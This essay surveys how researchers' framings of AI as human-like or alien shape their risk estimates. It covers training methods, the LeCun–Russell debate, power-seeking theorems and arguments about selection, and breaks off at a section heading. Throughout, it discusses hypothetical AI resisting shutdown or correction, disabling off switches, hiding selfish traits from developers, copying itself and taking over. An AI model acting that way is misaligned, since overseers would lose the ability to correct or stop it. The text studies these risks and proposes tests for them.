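# Human-like or alien: how AI researchers' assumptions about machine minds shape their estimates of risk

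## What human-like and alien mean when said of a machine

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what an advanced AI system is. Some treat it as a mind much like a person's. Others treat it as an alien mind, so different from ours that human experience is a poor guide to it. A third group thinks that describing it as either kind of mind is misleading. Each of these views is a framing, an assumption about what the system is that people use to predict what it will do. Those predictions influence estimates of how dangerous AI is, including p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

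People apply the words "human-like" and "alien" to different features of the same machine, which confuses debates from the start. A system can learn everything it knows from human writing and still compute in a way that no brain does. Telling these features apart takes some knowledge of how developers build such systems.

### How developers make an AI assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers write a training procedure that sets these strengths, but they do not write the model's rules of behaviour.

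The first stage is pre-training. The network receives a document up to some point and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the connections so that the actual continuation becomes slightly more probable. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of work on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network cannot reliably continue a worked multiplication without some grasp of how to multiply, or a story about two colleagues competing for the same job without some model of what each of them wants. They use the word persona for a character that a language model can simulate in this way.

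Pre-training produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. Given a quiz question about the capital of Italy, it may respond with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, uses this example to show that a base model continues the text when a user wants an answer.

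Post-training is all the training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early assistant, needed only about 13,000 such demonstrations from human writers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026); developers now often use millions, many of them machine-written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

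In a newer kind of reinforcement learning, a program rather than a person judges the model's attempts at a task, for example by checking whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA describes training a model this way on tasks that included operating a computer terminal, office work, software engineering and search. The model made 16 attempts at each task. To turn such a model into a working agent, developers add software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results.

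The mix of these stages matters to the dispute about framings. Pre-training ties the model to what people write, and human feedback ties it to what they like. A program that checks answers rewards any answer that passes, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way.

### Four respects

A machine can resemble people or differ from them in its origin, its inner workings, its profile of abilities and its motives, if it has any. Its origin includes both the process that produced it and the material that process drew on. Its inner workings are the computations that lead from input to output, and its profile of abilities is what it does well and what it does badly. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) sorts possible minds along similar lines. In this scheme, a mind may be a copy of an existing one, a product of evolution or a deliberate design. It may solve harder or easier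 classes of problem, and it may have many goals, changing goals or no final goal.

In people these features occur together. Someone who can prove a theorem can also count the letters in a short word, and generally wants to stay alive. A machine can have some of these features without the others. Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, made this point about consciousness in a 2018 contribution to Edge, an online magazine of scientists' ideas. He wrote that several aspects of consciousness tend to occur together in humans, and that an artificial system might have only some of them.

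In 2017 researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained networks that started from random connections and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. The origin of such a chess program is about as alien as possible, since people supplied only the rules. Its inner workings include a search through far more positions than any grandmaster could consider. Its abilities are lopsided, as it can beat the world champion but cannot explain what a bishop is. Yet anyone can predict that it will play to win, as a human opponent would, and that is the most important fact about its behaviour. It has none of a human player's other motives, so it does not mind losing or resist being shut down between games.

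A chatbot differs from the chess program on almost every count. It had no childhood or ancestors, but nearly everything it learned from was produced by people, so its origin is mixed. Its architecture is very unlike a brain, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, though that alone does not settle whether it forms similar concepts. Its abilities are broad where the chess program's are narrow, but researchers call them jagged, meaning that they combine strengths and weaknesses that would be surprising in one person. Language models with advanced mathematical skills have wrongly given 9.11 as greater than 9.9. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Lists of such gaps quickly go out of date and are a poor guide to what the next model will be unable to do.

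The chatbot's motives are the hardest of the four to determine. Assistants often express frustration when a task goes badly, although Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the training of their own company's assistant that directly rewards it. The machine may have something in it that works as frustration does in a person, or it may equally be reproducing what frustrated people write in similar situations.

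"AI is alien" is therefore at least four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. The chess program has alien circuitry but a familiar goal, checkmate, so alien circuitry alone doesn't establish alien motives. Inferring human motives from a warm manner also requires an explanation of why training on human talk would produce human motives as well as human-sounding talk.

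### What a system can do and what it will tend to do

A risk estimate must consider a system's abilities and its tendencies separately. Specialists call the tendencies propensities, and the distinction now appears in official documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research on propensities as the study of how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that could undermine human control. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers to consider a model's propensities and its "affordances", roughly the tools and access that it has, as well as its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues also consider the channels through which an AI can reach other systems, how critical those systems are, and what it has permission to do there.

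The probability that an AI system deliberately causes a disaster is the product of three factors: the probability that it is able to, the probability that it tries if able, and the probability that nobody stops it if it tries. Suppose two researchers both put the first and last factors at one half. If one puts the chance of an attempt at 2 per cent and the other puts it at 60 per cent, their totals are 0.5 per cent and 15 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of thirty even though they agree about what the machine can do.

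Framings affect estimates of both factors, but in different ways. For ability, the human-like framing implies that a machine's skills come bundled as they do in people and go no higher than the human maximum. This can mislead an observer who sees fluent legal prose and assumes a lawyer's judgment behind it, or who takes "very intelligent" to mean a brilliant professor and nothing beyond. An alien framing removes both assumptions without providing an estimate of its own. The observer then has to test each ability separately, and the machine could be much weaker than people or much stronger.

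Framing matters more for estimates of what a machine tends to do than of what it can do, partly because tendencies are harder to measure. Testers can establish that a model is able to break into a computer by watching it do so. To learn whether it would do so unprompted, they have to watch it when it has no reason to act differently for observers, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Researchers therefore rely on assumptions for what they can't observe. A human-like framing suggests familiar motives, including ambition and resentment but also loyalty and conscience, and the risk estimate depends on which of these one expects the machine to have. An alien framing removes these motives. Some people then expect the machine to have no drives at all (standing tendencies to seek something, such as survival or dominance, whatever the task),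 while others expect it to have goals in which human welfare has no place.

Behaviour that looks like a human drive need not come from one. Yampolskiy summarises an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who used microeconomic theory to predict that intelligent machines would protect themselves and acquire resources because both help with practically any goal. The general claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. If it is true, an observer cannot tell from resistance to shutdown alone whether a machine is imitating frightened people or pursuing an alien goal that requires it to stay switched on.

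### Sloman and Yudkowsky

The idea of comparing minds feature by feature predates current AI. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which set out the task of describing what kinds of mind there could be. As Yampolskiy recounts it, Sloman held that this space contains many discontinuities, so it is neither a smooth scale nor a simple division between things with minds and things without. He proposed working at two levels, surveying what different minds can do and exploring how different underlying mechanisms might explain it. On this approach, asking which capacities an AI system shares with us is more useful than asking whether it "really" has a mind.

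Yampolskiy later tried to put the idea in formal terms. If every mind is a program, and every program is a string of binary digits, then each mind corresponds to a whole number. There are also infinitely many minds, because one can always copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the favourite number to N+1. The proof is sound given its premises, but it is no evidence of deep variety, since the minds in this series differ only in their favourite number. The more substantial claim is that all human minds, with nearly the same bodies and brains, fill a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

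Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a practical lesson from that claim. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) treated anthropomorphism as a systematic error in reasoning about AI. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human, whether or not it has them. Yudkowsky argued that nobody is entitled to assume that AI in general has them.

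Yudkowsky's argument against anthropomorphism starts from biology. A complex adaptation needs many genes at once. If it needs ten, and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection can build a complex adaptation only when nearly every member of the species carries the genes for it. People therefore share the same basic emotional and mental equipment and differ in the details. They also evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which worked because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human. AI designs do not share this inheritance. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a map on which all humans occupy a tiny circle, all biological life a slightly larger one, and minds in general everything else. He concludes that this expanse "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

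The chapter also cites evidence that the habit is hard to break. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave one group of people stories about God, and another group otherwise identical stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. People who read about God stated firmly that God could attend to many things at once, but when they retold the stories, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Readers of the Uncomp version also gave the computer human limits, though to a lesser degree. Yudkowsky describes a subtler version of the error. A pulp magazine illustrator, told that a giant insect would have no reason to desire a human woman, might reply that an advanced insect would come to see the appeal of soft skin. The illustrator would still be giving the insect a human preference, but presenting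 it as a conclusion the insect reached by itself.

Barrett and Keil's result shows that people anthropomorphise without noticing, but it cannot show that they are wrong about any particular machine. Yudkowsky's map of possible minds has a similar limit. The size of the space matters less than which part of it developers reach, and they do not pick designs at random. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, nobody was building AI by training a network to predict most of what people have ever put online. A defender of the human-like framing can accept the whole map and reply that such training steers AI towards the small region occupied by human minds. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it makes a machine's motives human-like or only its manner, and Yudkowsky's argument does not settle that.

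Yudkowsky argued in the chapter that the greatest danger is that people conclude too early that they understand AI, and in particular that they trust a system to be friendly without knowing what would make it so. He did not argue that alien minds are hostile. His warning also applies to expecting an AI to feel a film villain's disgust with humanity, because that disgust is as human a trait as kindness.

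### Who draws which conclusion

Neither framing implies a particular level of risk, then, and prominent researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from each. In *Scientific American*'s *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador treated alienness as a reason for reassurance. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treated it as a reason for alarm in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Marks and colleagues find some grounds for optimism in human likeness, while Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks and the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, sees it as a reason not to build machines in our image. All these researchers infer a machine's motives from its origin, but they differ over whether the absence of natural selection, the blindness of the training process, or the human text matters most.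 In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't make that inference and look instead at how people deploy and control the technology.

| Framing | Conclusion | Who | Reason in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | Reassured | LeCun and Zador, in Scientific American | Machines did not evolve, so they have no instinct to survive or dominate |
| Alien | Alarmed | Yudkowsky and Soares | Training produces goals that nobody chose and that leave no room for people |
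| Human-like | Partly reassured | Marks and colleagues | Assistants act like characters from human text, which people can understand and shape |
| Human-like | Alarmed | Bengio | Machines that resemble people may share the human drive for self-preservation |
| Neither | Reassured about takeover, concerned about misuse and other harms | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is a technology like others, and people can keep control of it |

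## The argument that machines have no drive to dominate

The best-known reason for finding alien machines reassuring comes from LeCun and Zador's 2019 essay in Scientific American. It begins with a diagnosis of why people fear AI. We descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped an individual to rise in the group and leave offspring, so we expect anything intelligent to want to be in charge. LeCun and Zador think this confuses an ability with a motive. Their argument has roughly four steps:

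1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies means and not ends.
2. The drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection, which built them into nervous systems because they helped animals to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI system will have only the goals that people give it, and will not seek power of its own accord.

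LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to a pair of horns, which an animal can use to dominate others but which do not make it want to. They conclude that an accidental takeover is very unlikely, and that if robots ever fight a world war, people will have ordered them to. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since they expect armies to use it as a weapon and employers to replace workers with it.

LeCun and Zador cite other clever animals as evidence that intelligence and dominance are separate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy or matriarch. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though competing males sometimes fight over them. Because the two sexes are about equally intelligent but behave very differently, they suggest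 that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

The animals support the first step well, because they show that high intelligence can exist without a wish to rule. They are much weaker evidence about survival, since a female orangutan that never fights for rank will still flee from a tiger. The argument also depends on natural selection being the only possible source of self-protective behaviour, which the animals can't show. Most of the later dispute is about whether something that didn't evolve might also act to survive.

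### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. One commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never answered the main worry, that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. He argued that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then made the same point with a simpler example, a robot that fetches coffee.

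Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 0.01 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it disables the switch first, the coffee is certain to arrive and the score is 1. A robot that picks the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch. In Russell's version, the robot has a button that switches off the human, and it presses the button however small the risk of interruption. Russell stressed that the designer had put in "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

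Russell's example is consistent with most of LeCun and Zador's argument. A person chose the robot's objective, which came from neither the robot's intelligence nor natural selection. The robot has no general drive that operates whatever its task, but it still acts to stay switched on because this particular objective requires it. This is instrumental convergence in its simplest form, a second source of self-protection that the argument leaves out.

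The example shows less about how strong that tendency will be. Disabling the switch gains the robot only 0.01, and any loss larger than that would reverse the choice. In general, the robot gains by preventing shutdown only if it loses less by doing so than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of finishing. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a formal treatment of human override, accepts this limit. Any goal that requires an agent to keep operating for a time gives it a reason to avoid being stopped during that time, but knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

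Zador asked why attacking people would be the robot's best plan, given that they would retaliate. If an attack carries a 0.03 chance that others destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, attacking is worth only 0.97 and leaving the switch alone is better. Zador compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a correct answer but not one anyone should expect. He added that an all-powerful robot would not need to murder anyone either, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. The threat of retaliation is a good reason to expect less violence from machines that people can still defeat, but a weaker reason to expect less resistance to being switched off, because people won't retaliate against quiet resistance until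 they notice it.

### LeCun's five replies

LeCun answered Russell with five points, none of which relies on the fact that machines did not evolve. The first was that a robot's motive to resist shutdown ends with its task. Once the coffee is on the table, the robot gains nothing by staying on, and its owner can turn it off. This is true of errands, but a person who notices something going wrong will want to stop the robot in the middle of the task, when it still has a reason to resist. Some objectives also have no natural end. Olds's stock trader, for example, could always make more money.

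The way people write a machine's objective may also give it a reason to protect itself after its task is done. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. A designer might reward the coffee robot for keeping its battery charged, because it can't deliver coffee with a flat battery. The robot would then have a reason to guard its power supply even after delivering the coffee. It would be pursuing a goal that a person gave it, as LeCun and Zador expect, but the person never meant to give it that goal.

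LeCun next argued that designers would add safeguards. He thought someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without them. He compared Russell's worry to the fear that cars without brakes would kill people, and saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. In the example, the designer could subtract 0.05 whenever the robot disables its switch. Disabling it would then be worth 0.95, less than the 0.99 for leaving it alone, so the robot would leave it alone.

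The penalty fails if it is too small for the situation. If the chance of interruption rises from 0.01 to 0.10, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.90, and the robot disables it despite the penalty. The penalty also covers only actions the designer thought of. If the robot can lock its owner out of the kitchen or start a copy of itself on another computer, and neither counts as disabling the switch, either action is still worth 1. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Russell, agreed that giving machines suitable values was still an unsolved research problem, but she saw solving it as part of building the machines.

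Language models have changed this part of the debate, because they can recognise caveats that nobody wrote down. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) tests one of Russell's scenarios, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and asked if it would consider doing the same. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its reply is a real answer to Mallah's point about listing caveats, but it is weaker evidence about conduct, because the model was answering a question and had no trials to run. A system can represent what people would object to and still be little influenced by it during a long task.

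LeCun's third point was that people would be able to correct an objective that turned out badly. Society already does this for humans through education and law, and LeCun expected it to be much easier with machines, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He thought autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that people could correct it. But a robot that scores plans by its present objective has the same reason to prevent correction as to prevent shutdown. If someone changes its objective from fetching coffee to fetching tea, no coffee arrives, just as if it had been switched off. Engineers therefore need the system to be corrigible (disposed to accept correction and shutdown) as well as physically possible to edit.

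Russell's preferred solution was to stop giving machines a fixed objective and make them uncertain about what people want. The coffee example shows why this might help. Suppose the robot believes that its owner would reach for the switch only if finishing the errand would do harm, worth −1. Disabling the switch then yields 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, while leaving it alone yields 0.99. The robot does better by letting its owner stop it, and nobody has to list the forbidden methods. But the result depends on the robot's beliefs about why people reach for switches. A robot convinced that its owner usually does so by mistake would again do better by disabling the switch.

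LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from a real case. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, mentioned that the company had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, reaching billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because bad effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them. The case shows that clever people can correct a bad objective, and also that they choose bad ones in the first place, which counts against calling the mistake unbelievably stupid. But the software that ranked Facebook posts had no way of opposing the correction, so the case tells us little about correcting a machine that can plan.

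The last two replies concern whether people could stop a hostile machine, whatever its motives. LeCun observed that any machine is subject to physics and vulnerable to attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. This is more reassuring for a robot in a kitchen than for software that can run on many computers at once. He also claimed that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That was a fair generalisation from board games, but stopping a rogue AI could involve computer security, finance and persuasion, and a machine that was good at all of these would not be very specialised. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defensive machines would be armed and could also have misaligned objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police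 than soldiers, with authority over AI systems only.

LeCun also suggested that if AI became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them instead. Bengio doubted this because networks that learn to judge other networks tend to be biased, and a network trained against a fixed judge can collapse into producing a single kind of output.

### What remained in dispute

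Bengio summed up the exchange while it was still going on. In his account, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to put dominance instincts into machines, and Russell replied that dangerous behaviour could arise without them, from an imperfect objective. The outcome then depended on whether people could handle the mismatch between the objectives they wrote and what they wanted. Bengio thought it reasonable to hope they could but was not sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. If so, they would disagree more about acceptable risk than about machines. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would amount to about eight million expected deaths.

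LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, and that objectives must therefore be open to change. But he rejected the claim that there was a high risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could modify. Existential threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked who had designed climate change. In his view, people created fossil-fuel companies to make profits, and the companies went on to outmanoeuvre everyone who tried to restrain them. Bengio worried that people would have less time to fix a flawed objective in a more powerful agent, because the agent could exploit the flaw more easily and do more damage with it. He also worried that one greedy or careless person could release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones.

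By this stage, LeCun no longer denied that machines would have a reason to protect themselves. He argued instead that competent engineers would outweigh or remove it, so his case rested on a claim about the people who build AI rather than on natural selection. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was fair in 2019 but is now dated. Networks at the time learned in advance and then carried out their task without reference to any objective. Developers now train agents to pursue goals over many steps, so what those agents do when someone interrupts them is a practical question.

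### Whether most goals favour staying switched on

Russell's robot example shows that one objective favours disabling a switch. The general claim covers very different kinds of goals, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking machines come from seeing machines as human, and wanted to know whether the tendency would appear in pure mathematics, where anthropomorphism could not explain it.

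Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy earns the most reward. They kept the layout of the world fixed and asked how the optimal policy would change as the rewards varied.

For example, suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can settle in any one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be distributed among these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four. If the agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, being switched off would be best in only one case in 1,000. The example includes no reward for survival itself.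 The optimal policy usually avoids shutdown because being switched off is only one of the possible outcomes, and staying on allows all the others.

The theorems make this precise. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of the futures open after another, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues also defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by the formula

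POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count. E means the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can move freely between two states, and stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, even if arbitrary rewards replace the usual scoring, under most reward functions the player does best by not letting the ghosts kill it straight away, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

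The theorems are good evidence that the tendency to seek power does not depend on human-like instincts. But real AI systems differ greatly from the agents in the proofs, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge many of the differences. The proofs assume that an agent acts optimally in a finite world it can see completely, while real tasks hide information and trained systems are rarely optimal. Designers also do not pick reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues noted. They conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power would mean disempowering anyone. In a follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker, provided that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the decision-maker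 towards different outcomes.

Turner has since criticised how people use such results. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken assumption that reinforcement learning produces a system that seeks reward. Turner argues that, in practice, reward mostly controls how strongly each training example adjusts the network, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. A theorem about what would maximise a reward function therefore may not describe a network trained with that function.

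The memo's other objection is that counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what training will produce. Turner illustrates this with a case from the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a network learned four-digit addition from a set of examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to new sums, since they can return anything outside the training set. A simple count would therefore predict that the network will fail on new sums, yet it learned to add. Training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others, and predicting whether it will produce a system that resists shutdown requires finding out which ones.

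Turner's retraction is limited in scope. In the memo, Turner disputes the idea that pre-training followed by a little human feedback will by itself create a scheming machine, and explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about training a model on the outcomes of tasks for a very long time, until it learned to pursue goals in general, Turner replied that this could be "a very bad idea" but would not obviously lead to disaster by default. Developers now routinely train agents on the outcomes of tasks, so the memo's reassurance largely does not apply to today's most capable systems.

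Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address part of this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This result is closer to real training than a theorem about optimal policies, but it doesn't establish how strongly training favours some of those goals over others, which the addition example shows to be decisive.

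One of Thorstad's further objections is a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would value.

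Thorstad also denies that it takes luck for an agent to accept shutdown. In theory, a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had those values swapped, but an ordinary upbringing makes that very unlikely. The comparison is a fair reply to an argument that treats all possible values as equally likely. But it is reassuring about AI only if training teaches a machine values about as reliably as an upbringing teaches a person, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

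A machine could resist shutdown without trying to take over the world. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money helps with most of what people want, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The coffee robot would, because it values only coffee. How far the example applies to real systems therefore depends on how single-minded they turn out to be.

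Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, falls between Turner's early theorems and Thorstad's scepticism. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but thinks it may predict little, since one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes it hard to test, because it applies least to the systems researchers can safely study.

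### Whether competition could breed selfish machines

LeCun and Zador's third step, that AI did not go through natural selection, has also been challenged. Dan Hendrycks, who researches catastrophic risks from AI, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems in future. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out this argument and reply to it. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. AI products in a competitive market meet all three, because they differ, some succeed, and developers base new versions on the successful ones. Since natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish and power-seeking AI.

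Boudry and Friederich accept that the market meets the conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs because aggressive dogs were unlikely to be bred. Blind selection, in which only survival and reproduction decide which traits spread, favours selfishness. When intelligent breeders select, the result depends on what they want. Developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting rivals in the wild. Improvements also spread between companies, and engineers redesign whole systems at once, which makes the process even less like biological evolution. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI is domesticated, but warn that this does not make it safe, since some people breed dogs to fight and armies may want lethal machines.

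Boudry and Friederich respond to the concern that competition could push developers to breed dangerous traits unintentionally by comparing AI with two other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and therefore more ways to go wrong, and that its makers understand it less well. Early plant breeders did not understand heredity either, and they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

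The analogy with breeding is persuasive for traits that breeders can see. It is easy to tell that a dog bites, but an AI system that understood how its developers were selecting might hide the traits they were selecting against. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so natural selection cannot be what made it selfish. This answers Hendrycks well but helps LeCun and Zador less, because instrumental convergence could make a system self-protective without any selection, and Boudry and Friederich leave that argument outside their scope.

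The comparison with domestication also makes it important to know what developers select for. If getting round obstacles helps an agent finish tasks, reinforcement learning strengthens that habit, and the agent may treat a person who tries to interrupt it as another obstacle. This can happen even if nobody wants a stubborn agent. Developers can select against stubbornness, for example by rewarding agents that stop when told to, but only if they think to test for it and the tests resemble real use.

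Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's argument only for AI systems that "go feral", which in animals means escaping human control of their breeding. Such systems could copy themselves and compete for computing power and money without supervision, and selection might then favour those best at staying alive and eliminating rivals. But Boudry and Friederich think very intelligent systems would probably plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would remove this route to selfishness, but humans would still not be in charge.

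### What to check in a real system

An AI system's lack of an evolutionary past is a reason not to assume that it has ambition or a fear of death, but an assessor should still test how it responds to interruption. Following the coffee robot example, the test could vary how much of the task remains, how likely a shutdown is, and what the system must do or give up to prevent one. The assessor should also check whether the system has been told that people may stop it, whether it accepts a change of objective as readily as a change of tools, and whether it can protect itself in ways that the safeguards do not cover. If the system can start copies of itself, the assessor needs to know who can find and delete them.

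The results would help to separate the two explanations of self-protection. If a system resists shutdown halfway through a task but accepts it once the task is complete, its behaviour fits Russell's account. LeCun's first reply would then hold, but there would be less reason to share his confidence in safeguards if the system had been clearly told to allow the interruption. Resistance after the task was over, or when the system had no task, would be direct evidence against the claim that machines have only the goals people give them, unless a developer had rewarded self-protection by mistake. Russell's robot would be a poor model of capable agents if they regularly left an easily disabled off switch alone during long, valuable tasks, without being trained or told to do so and without any sign that they knew of the test.

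## The argument that training produces alien motives

Turner objected to the power-seeking theorems because a network trained with a reward may end up pursuing something else. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same observation but are far more pessimistic. They deny that present training methods can give a machine the goal its makers intend, whereas LeCun and Zador expected machines to have only the goals that people give them. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically every mental task. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) quotes its thesis that if anyone builds such a system with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

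The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a critic of the argument, gives the clearest outline of it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, but he wrote that he spoke only for himself and that the company had not reviewed it. In his reconstruction, current methods leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training. Such an AI's favourite world would be almost worthless to people. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so if people built one with current methods, they would lose everything they value.

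### From rewarded behaviour to a worthless world

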